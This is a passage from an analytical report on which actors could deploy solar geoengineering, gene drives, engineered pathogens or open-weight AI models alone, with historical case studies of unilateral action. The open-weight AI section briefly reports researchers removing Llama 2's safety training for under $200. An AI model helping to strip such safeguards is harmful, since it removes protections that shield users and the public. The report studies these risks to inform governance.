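Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could run such a programme for decades against strong opposition. They base this on the two countries' lead in economic output and military spending. In 2023, adjusted for differences in prices, China's economy produced about $33 trillion and the American economy $27 trillion, while India came third with about $13 trillion. The United States spent roughly three times as much on its armed forces as China and about eight times as much as Russia.

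The researchers imagine India starting a programme that both superpowers oppose. China could stop selling India the ingredients its large pharmaceutical industry needs. It could also pressure Russia, which supplies and maintains much of India's military equipment and increasingly depends on China. Either superpower could attack India's digital networks. India might endure any one of these measures for a while, but probably not all of them for thirty years.

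Horton and colleagues expect a programme to go ahead if both superpowers support it and to fail if both oppose it, but they regard the outcome of a dispute between the two as "unknowable in the abstract". The conclusion therefore does not mean that either superpower could defy the other. Such a dispute could also be dangerous, because new airbases and advanced engines would add to the two countries' existing suspicions of each other.

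Three Cold War episodes serve as evidence. Both superpowers supported scientific research in Antarctica, which went ahead under a 1959 treaty. Both also wanted to end atmospheric nuclear tests, and after they banned their own in 1963, every other nuclear state eventually stopped too. They disagreed about Project West Ford, an American attempt to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the experiment, but the United States went ahead in 1963. Better communications satellites soon made the needles unnecessary.

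The history of nuclear testing is some evidence against the theory. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, 11 and 17 years after the 1963 ban, and neither was a superpower. They stopped atmospheric testing once they could test underground, France with secret American help and China probably with some as well. A determined middle power might run an aerosol programme for just as long, but the programme would be easier to disrupt than nuclear testing because it would depend on thousands of flights a year from a few fixed bases.

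### Smaller programmes and a different balance of power

Horton and colleagues assume that the United States and China will dominate the world until at least the middle of the century. If India caught up, a third country could persist with deployment. Other states would also have more freedom if the superpowers did not much care, a possibility the researchers mention but do not analyse. When they wrote, neither superpower had an official position on solar geoengineering. *Research update* from CONSTRAIN, a European climate research project, also concludes that only major powers could deploy at scale, but that could easily mean more than two countries.

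The size and speed of the programme matter even more. SRM360 compares three sizes:

| Programme | Sulphur dioxide | Aircraft | Cost | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stunt with no effect on the climate | 5 tonnes, once | One modified business jet | About $30 million | Possible today |
| 0.1°C of global cooling from the Arctic | 2 million tonnes a year | Modified airliners | Billions of dollars a year | At least ten years |
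| 1°C of global cooling | 12 million tonnes a year | Hundreds of new aircraft | Tens of billions of dollars a year | At least twenty years |

Based on the last row, a country that started preparing in 2027 would not be ready until 2047, leaving three years to produce the full 1°C in the 2050 scenario. Only a wartime effort could meet that date, so the scenario is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

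An Arctic programme avoids both of the main obstacles, because the stratosphere begins as low as 7 kilometres above the poles, within reach of a modified Boeing 777, and the deployer needs no tropical airfields. Canada would be among the states best placed to run one, although it is among the worst placed for a planet-wide programme. However, particles fall out sooner near the poles, so each tonne provides only about 60 per cent as much cooling.

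The same aircraft could serve both poles, since they would be needed at each pole only in its summer, when there is sunlight to reflect. According to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Smith, who has studied this option, still thought only the largest economies could afford the initial investment. He also pointed out that nobody had yet done a field experiment on aerosol injection in the stratosphere itself.

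A government might also deliberately start small. Horton and colleagues accept that any of their ten states could begin a programme large enough to alter the stratosphere worldwide but small enough for the government to deny that it was causing significant harm abroad. The superpowers might not think such a programme worth a confrontation. Once flights were routine, other governments might accept expansion more easily, or they might organise against it. This possibility weakens the two-state conclusion more than any doubt about the balance of power does, because a country can change the politics of geoengineering without being able to cool the planet by a full degree.

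### How the list of capable actors became shorter

Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, had reached a very different answer. They found that no existing aircraft could do the job, although an influential earlier study had assumed that modified business jets could. After consulting aircraft and engine manufacturers, they sketched a new plane with about twice the wing area of an airliner of similar weight and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board to make twice that weight of sulphur dioxide.

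A hypothetical programme to release sulphur dioxide from aircraft, starting in 2033, would halve the rate of warming. It would begin with 8 aircraft making about 4,000 flights a year and grow to 95 aircraft making 60,000. Over 15 years the fleet would release 24 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide at about $1,400 a tonne, for a total of roughly $34 billion, or $2.25 billion a year. By the end, the planet would be 0.3°C cooler than without the programme. These costs exclude monitoring for side effects, which might add another $3 billion a year.

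Around 50 countries had military budgets above $3 billion, and Smith and Wagner concluded that dozens had the money and expertise to deploy. Smith later helped to write the paper that reduced the number to ten and then to two. The number fell because the later paper's criteria were an aircraft industry and the ability to resist pressure, whereas Smith and Wagner had mostly considered whether countries could pay. The aircraft had not become much more expensive. At $1,400 a tonne, even 12 million tonnes a year would cost about $17 billion, which fits the "low 10s of billions" that the climate scientist Keith Shine gave in Sky News' *Reflecting sunlight into space could 'buy time' against global warming* (2025).

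The two papers disagree about who would build the planes. In 2018 Smith and Wagner thought such a small order would suit specialist designers better than Boeing or Airbus, and two experimental-aircraft firms reviewed their specifications. If Smith and Wagner were right, a country without a large aircraft industry could buy a small fleet. It would still need engines from a company like General Electric or Rolls-Royce, so the American and British governments could probably block the engine sale.

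Smith and Wagner also concluded that a country could not deploy in secret. Even the first year would involve thousands of flights by airliner-sized aircraft. An efficient programme would use bases at about 15 and 30 degrees north and south, and no country spans that range. In Africa, the bases at 30 degrees would be near Cairo and Durban.

A secretive government might use a single island on the equator instead. If its planes flew to the better latitudes, the long journeys would roughly double the fleet and the cost. If they released everything overhead, each tonne would cool the planet less, so they would have to carry more. Either way, there would be more flights to notice. This is a convincing argument that a full programme would be hard to hide, but a handful of test flights could escape attention.

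Private groups might use balloons instead of aircraft. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider whether environmental organisations and other non-state actors could use large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. No single government would control the whole effort, and shutting down one group would not stop the others. But balloons would probably cost too much for this to have much effect on the climate. Smith and Wagner estimate that they cost about $40,000 for each tonne of material lifted, 28 times as much as their aircraft. Cooling the planet by 0.1°C takes roughly a million tonnes a year, which would cost $40 billion. A movement with a million members would need $40,000 a year from each of them. Start-ups have used balloons on a tiny scale and have affected politics more than temperature.

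The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), the most recent assessment, also plays down the danger from small actors. The article, from Harvard's climate institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature. Many climate scientists seem more worried. In a *New Scientist* poll cited in a HeraldNet column, two-thirds of the climate researchers expected someone to attempt large-scale solar geoengineering by 2100, and more than half thought a "rogue actor" would drive it.

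Both could be right, because an attempt is much easier than lasting control, and a superpower that ignored everyone's objections would be a rogue actor too. The engineering evidence is better than a poll for judging what a billionaire or a small island state could achieve, but it cannot show whether a powerful government will behave sensibly. SRM360 argues that a rational leader would hold back, because the penalties would be immediate while the benefits would be slow, uncertain and shared with the whole world. That reasoning assumes the leader mainly wants a cooler climate. If governments pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, as Lazard suspects, they might accept penalties that the climate benefits alone would not justify.

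### The effects of uneven or uncoordinated cooling

Much of the research on solar geoengineering assumes a well-run programme, with releases in both hemispheres, wide international agreement and a commitment lasting decades or longer. The Royal Society expects such a programme to lower the average temperature and reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. It would also reduce average rainfall more than emission cuts that produced the same cooling, and it would not directly address ocean acidification.

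A lone deployer might cool one hemisphere more than the other. Climate models consistently show that the tropical rain belt would then move away from the cooler hemisphere. If a northern country released particles only in the north, the belt would shift south and the Sahel, the dry region along the southern edge of the Sahara, could lose much of its rain. Parts of the southern tropics would get more rain. An Arctic programme would have similar effects if the deployer expanded it to offset a lot of warming.

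A well-meaning government with no southern airfields could cause this harm. Jim Haywood, a climate scientist who worked on the Royal Society's report, warned against a rogue actor trying to cool one region in what it thinks is its own interest, according to e-mc2.gr's *Solar geoengineering in wrong hands could wreak climate havoc, scientists warn*.

Models are much better at predicting which way the rain belt would move than at predicting rainfall in a particular country. The Royal Society notes that researchers have used relatively few models to simulate solar geoengineering and that nobody can be sure which regions would be worse off. After a deployment, a country in drought might be unable to prove that the deployer had caused it, and the deployer would find it just as hard to prove that it had not.

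Several deployers acting separately could need more particles than a coordinated programme to get the same cooling. In October 2025 researchers at Columbia University compared a centrally managed programme with a "wild west" in which countries or private actors inject particles independently, according to The Debrief's *New Study Warns Planet-Cooling Stratospheric Aerosol Injections are Unpredictable, Risky*. The place, height and timing of a release affect how long the particles stay up and how much sunlight they reflect, so without coordination they could fall sooner and reflect less.

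The Columbia researchers also doubt that a deployer could avoid damaging the ozone layer by replacing sulphur with mineral powders such as calcium carbonate. The grains tend to clump, which could cut their cooling effect by up to 90 per cent, and keeping them apart might take equipment hundreds of times more powerful than the compressors on today's aircraft. Wagner, who also worked on this study, said deployment would not happen "the way that 99 percent of these papers model".

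Rivals would find unexpected events harder to handle than a single manager would. After a large volcanic eruption, operators would have to reduce their aerosol releases within weeks and might have to increase them in the opposite hemisphere to keep the two in balance. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021) discusses this case and argues that even cooperating governments might not respond quickly enough. It describes direct ecological catastrophe from aerosols as very unlikely and the risks of a small, well-coordinated programme as negligible. The main danger it identifies is that a large programme could suddenly stop.

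### Termination shock

Termination shock is the large and rapid warming that would follow if an aerosol programme stopped while greenhouse gas concentrations were still high. The warming that the aerosols had offset would return within one or two decades.

The size of the shock depends on how much warming the programme had been masking. If it had masked 1°C, the rebound would average 0.5 to 1°C a decade, on top of any warming already under way. The programme that Smith and Wagner costed would be masking 0.3°C after 15 years, so the rebound would be 0.15 to 0.3°C a decade, roughly doubling today's rate of warming. That would be harmful, but much less so than the first case.

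A short interruption would not matter, because enough particles would stay in the stratosphere for several months after the last flight for someone to resume before the climate changed suddenly. The danger comes from events that would ground the fleet for longer, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a solar storm that wrecked electrical systems. People would be least able to cope with a sudden change in the climate while also dealing with one of these disasters.

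A lone programme would have no partner to take over the flights, and other countries would have reasons to attack it. Voters might also end it by choosing a new president.

But the threat of termination shock would also protect the deployer. After thirty years of cooling, a country that bombed the airfields would also suffer the warming that followed. Opponents would therefore do best to act in the first few years, when stopping the programme would cause little warming.

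### Gene drives

Making a gene drive requires a breeding colony of the chosen species, people who know how to keep the colony alive and a laboratory that can edit the species' genes. A university department can afford all of this. Many laboratories have the general skills, though far fewer have made a drive that works well. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London put one into caged malaria mosquitoes. The drive spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed.

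A gene drive would spread as the insects bred, so nobody would have to keep it going against opposition. Charleston Noble and colleagues calculated in 2018 that even a small release of an efficient drive could reach most connected wild populations. A government that objected could arrest the scientists and close the laboratory, but this would not slow the spread.

Biology limits what a gene drive can do. Gene drives work only in species that reproduce sexually and are useful only in those with short generations, so nobody could use one to alter a human population within a lifetime. Even among mosquitoes, a drive could take years to cross a continent. Resistance has defeated many designs in the laboratory, and it can also evolve in wild insects.

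The likely harms from a gene drive are ecological and political. Removing a species could affect others that depend on it, and one reckless release could turn the public against the whole technology. Losing public support would be serious because gene drives might help control malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. A faulty drive would probably kill very few people directly, which makes it a different kind of risk from an engineered pathogen.

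### Engineered pathogens

The equipment for work on pathogens is common in medical research, and it is less conspicuous than a fleet of new aircraft. Skill has been the main barrier, because much of what an experienced microbiologist knows is hard to learn from written instructions. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, yet its anthrax attack in 1993 did not make anyone seriously ill. The Soviet Union built biological weapons, but its programme employed tens of thousands of people.

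These examples suggest that few actors are able to cause a pandemic deliberately. But the examples are several decades old, and biological tools have since become much cheaper and easier to use. Estimates of how many people could now cause one deliberately vary widely, and researchers have good reasons not to test them. Laboratories that could start an outbreak by accident add to the number of actors who pose a risk.

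The harm could be far greater than that of any other technology considered here. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the coronavirus pandemic. Whatever the virus's origin, the pandemic showed how much harm a single pathogen can do when people have no immunity. Vaccines, quarantines and treatments can limit an outbreak but cannot undo it.

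### Open-weight AI models

Creating a powerful model is much harder than releasing or using one. Developers of leading models need experienced engineers and thousands of specialised chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 used 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Several governments and a larger number of companies can afford training on this scale. Some laws treat the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough sign of its capability.

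Once an AI model exists, its developer can publish it at almost no cost, and so can an employee or thief who has copied the file. Altering a published model can also be cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. The largest models need expensive hardware to run, but users can rent it by the hour.

The harm from releasing a model depends on what it can do and what people already have. A model that made it much easier to attack hospitals' computers would be dangerous if nothing similar were available, but would add little danger if ten equally capable models were already free to download. The riskiest release is therefore the first one to offer a dangerous ability to everybody. The developer may not know that its model has that ability, because users often get more out of a model after its release by training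 it further or connecting it to other software.

### Comparing the four technologies

Of the four technologies, solar geoengineering has the most detailed studies of who could deploy it alone, yet it seems to be the one that the fewest actors could deploy alone with serious effect. It is also the only one that stops working when the deployer stops. Governments have to act on the others before release, with fewer signs to guide them. The entries below for aerosols rest on published engineering estimates, while those for gene drives, pathogens and AI models are rougher judgements.

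| | Cost | Equipment | Skill | Visibility beforehand | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planet-wide aerosol injection** | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Hundreds of new aircraft and bases in both hemispheres | A national aerospace industry | High, for years | Particles fall out within about two years, but a sudden stop could cause termination shock |
| **Gene drive** | Within a university department's budget | A genetics laboratory and a breeding colony | Specialist team | Low unless the team publishes its work | No reliable way to recall it; resistance may weaken it |
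| **Engineered pathogen** | Uncertain; far below an aerosol programme | Mostly ordinary laboratory equipment | High, but probably falling | Very low | None once it spreads widely; medicine can limit the harm |
| **Open-weight model: creating and releasing it** | Millions of dollars or much more | Thousands of advanced chips | Experienced engineering team | Moderate during training, low just before release | None once others have copies |
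| **Open-weight model: altering and using it** | Hundreds of dollars or less for some models | Rented or personal computers | Moderate, often low | Very low | Depends on what the user does |

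## What happened when someone acted alone

As far as the public knows, nobody has tried to cool the whole planet or released a gene drive into the wild, so the evidence on acting alone comes from smaller cases. Some had only slight effects abroad, but they show how people got past the rules, who caught them and what consequences they faced.

### Iron off Haida Gwaii

In 2007 the American businessman Russ George and his company, Planktos, planned to add iron to the high seas and sell carbon credits. Much of the ocean is short of iron, so adding some makes algae bloom, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air. Campaigners publicised the plan, the authorities in the Canary Islands turned away the company's ship, and by February 2008 the company had run out of money.

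A few years later George was chief scientist on another attempt. Old Massett, a Haida village on the islands of Haida Gwaii off western Canada, had invested $2.5 million in a project to revive its salmon by feeding the food chain they depend on. In July 2012 he and a crew of 11 took a chartered fishing boat about 320 kilometres offshore, mixed 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust with seawater and pumped it overboard. They returned to port for another 20 tonnes and went out again in August.

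In 2008 the parties to two treaties, on biodiversity and on dumping at sea, had agreed that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for research. Critics accused George of breaking both agreements. Edward Parson, an American legal scholar, replied that the biodiversity decisions were only advisory, so the project had not violated international law. John Disney, the project's president, said the project had followed every applicable rule and that replacing a natural nutrient was not pollution.

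Most people first heard about the release in October 2012, when campaigners alerted *The Guardian*. By then the bloom had largely dispersed. Canadian environmental officers searched the company's office in March 2013, and the company dismissed George in May. He sued, and the company responded by accusing him of lying about his qualifications. Prosecutors do not appear to have brought charges.

Alaskan fishermen landed a record catch of pink salmon in 2013, and George took the credit. Food inspectors had also found more domoic acid, a poison that some algae make, on the northern coast of Haida Gwaii in late 2012. With only one release and no untreated patch of sea for comparison, nobody could trace either the salmon or the poison to the iron. The company published its data in 2014, but Jeff Tollefson reported in *Nature* in 2017 that scientists had seen no evidence that the experiment worked.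 An actor willing to share results may still teach others very little if nobody else helped design the test.

George had the agreement of Old Massett, a community with a better claim than most to decide about its own salmon. But the iron went into the open Pacific, where many other people also fish.

### Balloons from Mexico to Nevada

Luke Iseman took the idea for Make Sunsets partly from *Termination Shock*, a 2021 novel by Neal Stephenson in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the stratosphere without anyone's permission. In April 2022 Iseman released two balloons of sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California. They carried no instruments, so he could not tell whether they had reached the stratosphere. He had not asked the Mexican government for permission, and it had no rule specifically for such flights.

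His actions became public because he told *MIT Technology Review*, which published the story that December. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering. According to SRM360, no further details had emerged more than two years later. The company moved its launches to Nevada and California. Michigan Public's *Startups want to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight* (2024) describes the founders arriving in a motorhome at a car park near San Jose for a launch.

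US law requires people who try to modify the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but they do not need its approval. Iseman says he files the reports. By spring 2025 the company had launched 147 balloons and sold 128,000 "cooling credits", according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*. The largest balloons held less than two kilograms of sulphur dioxide, while a passenger jet crossing the United States emits more than six kilograms.

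Make Sunsets makes a much bolder claim with its credits than with its balloons. Green Prophet's *Make Sunsets is launching geo-engineered cooling credits with VC money* says one credit represents a gram of sulphur dioxide, which the company claims offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Much of that carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a buyer would have to keep buying credits. At a gram each, 128,000 credits come to 128 kilograms, roughly one eight-millionth of the amount needed to cool the planet by 0.1°C for a year.

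In April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless gave the company 30 days to answer questions under the Clean Air Act (EPA, 2025). It also said that Mexico had already banned the company, an error it later corrected. David Bookbinder, a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, called the demand "ridiculous" because industrial plants emit so much more. He was more worried about somebody putting tons of material into the stratosphere, since no federal rule would stop them. In 2024 he and others had petitioned for stricter reporting and a plan for regulation, but he had heard of no result.

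Make Sunsets replied to the agency with help from two former agency lawyers, according to Green Prophet's *Make America cool again, says Make Sunsets*. The company was still in business in December 2026, though Kloosterman (2026) reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that it had 13 months of cash left. The flights may end for lack of customers before any government stops them.

### A company that says it will wait

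Physicists who had worked in Israel's government laboratories founded Stardust Solutions, a solar geoengineering company, in 2023. It has raised $75 million, far more than any other company in the field. Stardust hopes to sell governments a complete system, with reflective particles, equipment to spread them and instruments to monitor the result. Undark (2025) likened the company to a defence contractor. In a paper on safety requirements, Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), who work at Stardust, say solar geoengineering may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades.

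Stardust has not tried to cool anything yet, but it told potential investors in 2023 that it had released "test particles" outdoors at low altitude. It did not tell the public. *Politico* revealed the releases in 2025, according to SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a register of outdoor experiments. The company says it was only checking its instruments, with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows. SRM360 still counts the tests as experiments because Stardust apparently meant them to help develop a deployable system. The smoke was probably harmless, and the episode matters more as evidence of how a company behaves when nobody requires it to report.

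The same investor presentation projected "global full-scale deployment" as soon as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. Stardust says the presentation is out of date.

Few national or international rules applied to any of this, so in April 2026 Stardust published its own voluntary code of conduct and a list of safety requirements. SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* collected reactions. Marianna Linz, of the research organisation Reflective, thought many of the principles were reasonable but said the company was in "clear violation" of them because it had disclosed nothing specific about its research. Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official whom Stardust had hired to advise it in 2024, called the principles welcome but insufficient. He wanted to know how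 the company was applying them, especially where they conflicted with making a profit.

Stardust answered part of this criticism six weeks later by publishing seven papers. They describe two particles. One is a tiny sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive, and the other has a core of calcium carbonate inside a silica shell. Manufacturers could add a signature to the particles to identify who had released them. *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reproduced the abstracts. One paper calls deployment "premature". Another describes how manufacturers could increase production of silica particles from 100 tonnes a year to a million in about seven years, at roughly $5 a kilogram.

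At that price, a million tonnes would cost $5 billion, not including the flights. Smith and Wagner estimated $1,400 a tonne for sulphur dioxide, including the flights, though the two materials reflect different amounts of sunlight per tonne. The particles also tend to clump, as the Columbia researchers had warned about other mineral powders. In Stardust's experiments, a water-repellent coating raised the share of material that separated into fine enough particles from 10 per cent to between 50 and 85 per cent.

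Experts who commented in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* thought Stardust had a long way to go. David Keith, a geoengineering researcher at the University of Chicago, liked the work on coatings but thought the dispersal method was a few orders of magnitude short of practical use. He saw no good case for starting with anything except sulphates, whose risks scientists understand better. Ali Akherati, an aerosol scientist at Reflective, said sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere would condense on the new particles, so they might cause the same problems as sulphates.

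Stardust's promise not to deploy alone leaves it unclear whose permission the company would need. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* (Meyer, 2025) that the technology would be ready by the end of the decade but that the company would wait for "global governments" to authorise its use. According to *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026), the company's leaders have consistently said they would allow use if a national government decided it was safe and necessary. If one government's approval is enough, Stardust could keep its promise and still supply a country that deploys the technology unilaterally.

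Investors will also want a return, and only governments are likely to buy. Keith and the Cornell climate scientist Daniele Visioni have warned that this could push such companies to lobby for deployment. Stardust had already lobbied the US Congress for months before journalists noticed, according to E&E News' *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*. Yedvab said the company was asking for oversight of research, not for money. In E&E News' *The strange and totally real plot to blot out the sun*, Pasztor worries that a billionaire with close ties to a government, probably the American one, might simply try geoengineering, and Stardust's restraint would not prevent that.

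### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, wanted to be the first to make children resistant to HIV. He recruited couples in which the man carried the virus, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos. The gene makes a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. One of the women gave birth to twin girls in the autumn of 2018, and another had a child the next year. The medical case was weak, because doctors could already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching the child. If the children pass the edits on to their descendants, the effects could in time cross borders, though far more slowly than those of a virus or an aerosol.

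Chinese ethical guidelines from 2003 forbade researchers to implant embryos they had experimented on, but set no clear penalty. The court that later convicted He Jiankui found that he and his colleagues had forged the ethical approval.

Antonio Regalado, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*, found the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials and published the story on 25 November 2018. Three days later, He Jiankui defended his work at a scientific summit in Hong Kong, where other researchers condemned it. Several American scientists had already known about his plans, and at least one knew of the pregnancy. Some had urged him to stop, but none raised a public alarm, and there was no obvious office where they could report a researcher in another country.

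In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo. The reaction may also have influenced Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos in the same way, but held back after his country's health ministry called it premature.

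None of this could restore the twins' genes. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and one girl still had a working copy of the gene He Jiankui had tried to disable. He had risked unintended genetic changes in both children and could not promise either of them immunity.

### Four satellites without a licence

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to offer cheap data links for devices such as sensors on remote farms. It built four satellites, each about the size of a sandwich, and booked places on an Indian rocket. American satellite operators need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio. In December 2017 the commission refused Swarm a licence because it feared that radar could not reliably track such small objects. Operators in any country would then be unable to steer their own satellites away from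 them.

The satellites went up anyway in January 2018. Neither the broker that arranged the launch nor the Indian space agency stopped it. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, made the story public in March. The commission withdrew its permission for Swarm's next launch and warned the rest of the industry to check for licences. That December, Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer supervision.

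Commissioner Michael O'Rielly doubted that a penalty of this size would deter anyone, though he thought the bad publicity might. The company won a licence for 150 satellites in 2019 and sold itself to SpaceX in 2021, which suggests he was right about the penalty.

The original four satellites turned out to be trackable, so Swarm may have been right about the facts. But the commission had to decide before anyone could check. Letting each company launch whenever it was confident would have risked the unilateralist's curse, in which the company that most underestimates the danger is the one most likely to act.

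### Experiments in space during the Cold War

The United States ran much larger experiments than any of these companies did. In August and September 1958 its forces secretly exploded three small nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic. Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at a government laboratory, had suggested that the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from the explosions, and that the trapped electrons might damage incoming missiles. The operation, called Argus, broke no treaty. *The New York Times* revealed it about seven months later.

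On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a far larger weapon, of 1.4 megatons, 400 kilometres above the Pacific to learn how such explosions would affect missiles and communications. This time it had announced the test, called Starfish Prime, and foreign scientists had protested. President Kennedy said that James Van Allen, who had discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, did not expect the test to harm them.

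The explosion put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. It also created a new belt of radiation that helped to disable at least six satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. American officials had consulted good scientists and confidently predicted that the extra radiation would fade quickly. But nobody had set off such an explosion on that scale before, and some of the radiation lasted for years.

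The Soviet Union carried out its own high-altitude explosions that autumn. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Starfish Prime probably contributed less to the treaty than public fear of radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. Both superpowers also knew that they could continue testing underground.

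The United States took more care with Project West Ford, its attempt to put copper needles into orbit. Astronomers feared that the needles would interfere with their telescopes, and the International Astronomical Union objected before the first launch. The Kennedy administration published details of the plan and promised not to launch more needles until scientists had studied the effects of the first batch. The engineers also chose an orbit from which the pressure of sunlight would push most of the needles into the atmosphere within a few years.

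The first batch of needles, launched in 1961, failed to spread out. The second formed a thin belt in May 1963, and astronomers found that it did little harm. Most of the needles came down within a few years as planned, but some clumps are still in orbit. In December 1963 the United Nations General Assembly declared that governments should consult each other before space experiments that might cause harmful interference, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this a legal duty.

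The government had listened to critics and changed its plans without giving them a veto, and the new rule did not give them one either. West Ford is still the better example of how to act over objections, because the project started with a batch small enough to study and its designers had planned how the needles would come down.

### Two companies that held back

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased AI models to learn what the models could do and to give defenders time to act. Publishing the methods could have helped criminals and spies read private messages or forge digital signatures, depending on which systems were affected.

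The companies told the US government first. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and did not publish their methods. They mentioned no law that required any of this. Their approach resembles a long-standing custom among security researchers, who usually warn whoever can fix a flaw before telling the public.

Three federal agencies disclosed the encryption flaws on 2 December, and three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found them. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both companies plan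 to move their own systems by the middle of 2027 to newer cryptography that the flaws do not affect.

Having only two known finders helped. If each holder of a secret had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly publishing it, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one would publish it would be 29 per cent with two holders and 97 per cent with twenty. Two companies can also talk to each other and decide jointly whether to publish.

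Restraint has sometimes failed even when only a few groups had to agree to it. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked the few laboratories studying nuclear fission to keep their results from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and could have lost credit for a major discovery by waiting. Szilard's group then published its own results too.

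The incentives in 2026 were different. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same cryptography as everyone else, so an attack could have hurt them and their customers. They could announce their discovery and get credit for it without revealing the method. They also had somewhere to report it, unlike the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's work. And because replacement standards already existed, they could hope to keep the method secret only until people switched. A laboratory that discovered how to make a virus more dangerous might have to keep the method secret indefinitely.

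This restraint may not last long. Two teams found weaknesses separately within months of each other, though the companies did not say whether they were the same ones, and other teams may soon follow. The companies acknowledge this, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". By announcing their findings, they also let every rival know that there were weaknesses to find.

The companies consulted one government about a problem that affects every country. The National Security Agency protects American secrets but also breaks foreign codes, and other governments may wonder which job it will put first. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that knowledge of where the internet is vulnerable is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Sharing that knowledge more widely would make a leak more likely, so seeking wider consent conflicts with keeping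 the flaws secret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the companies will not publish their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported the flaws.

### Who found out, and which cases are missing

Journalists or campaigners revealed most of these cases, usually months after the event:

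| Case | Delay before the public knew | Who made it public | Known consequence for the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus explosions, 1958 | About 7 months | *The New York Times* | None |
| Haida Gwaii, 2012 | About 3 months | Campaigners and *The Guardian* | Official search; George lost his job |
| Make Sunsets' first flights, 2022 | About 8 months | The founder and *MIT Technology Review* | Moved launches to the United States |
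| Stardust's low-altitude tests, by 2023 | About 2 years or more | *Politico* | Criticism |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | About a month after the birth | *MIT Technology Review* | Three years in prison and a fine |
| Swarm, 2018 | About 2 months | *IEEE Spectrum* | $900,000 payment |

Courts and regulators imposed real penalties only on He and Swarm. In both cases, one government clearly had authority over the actor and could show a breach of a national rule. The international decisions on ocean fertilisation were much harder to use against George. Six cases are too few to prove a general pattern, but they suggest that national rules matter more than international declarations when the actor is a person or a small company.

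No penalty stopped anyone in the table, because every penalty came after the release. The closest case to prevention was Planktos, which failed in 2008, when campaigners knew the plan in advance and a port turned the ship away.

These delays are probably shorter than usual. Iseman needed publicity to sell credits, and He wanted scientific fame, so both would have come forward eventually. An actor who wanted neither could stay hidden much longer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. If nobody had fallen ill, outsiders might never have known what the laboratory was making.

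Very small releases are also easy to miss. A hobbyist whose balloon bursts in a field has little reason to report it, and newspapers have little reason to cover it. At the other extreme, the record contains no engineered pandemic or planet-wide cooling programme, so we can infer little about how bad the worst case could be from the mild consequences of most of these cases.

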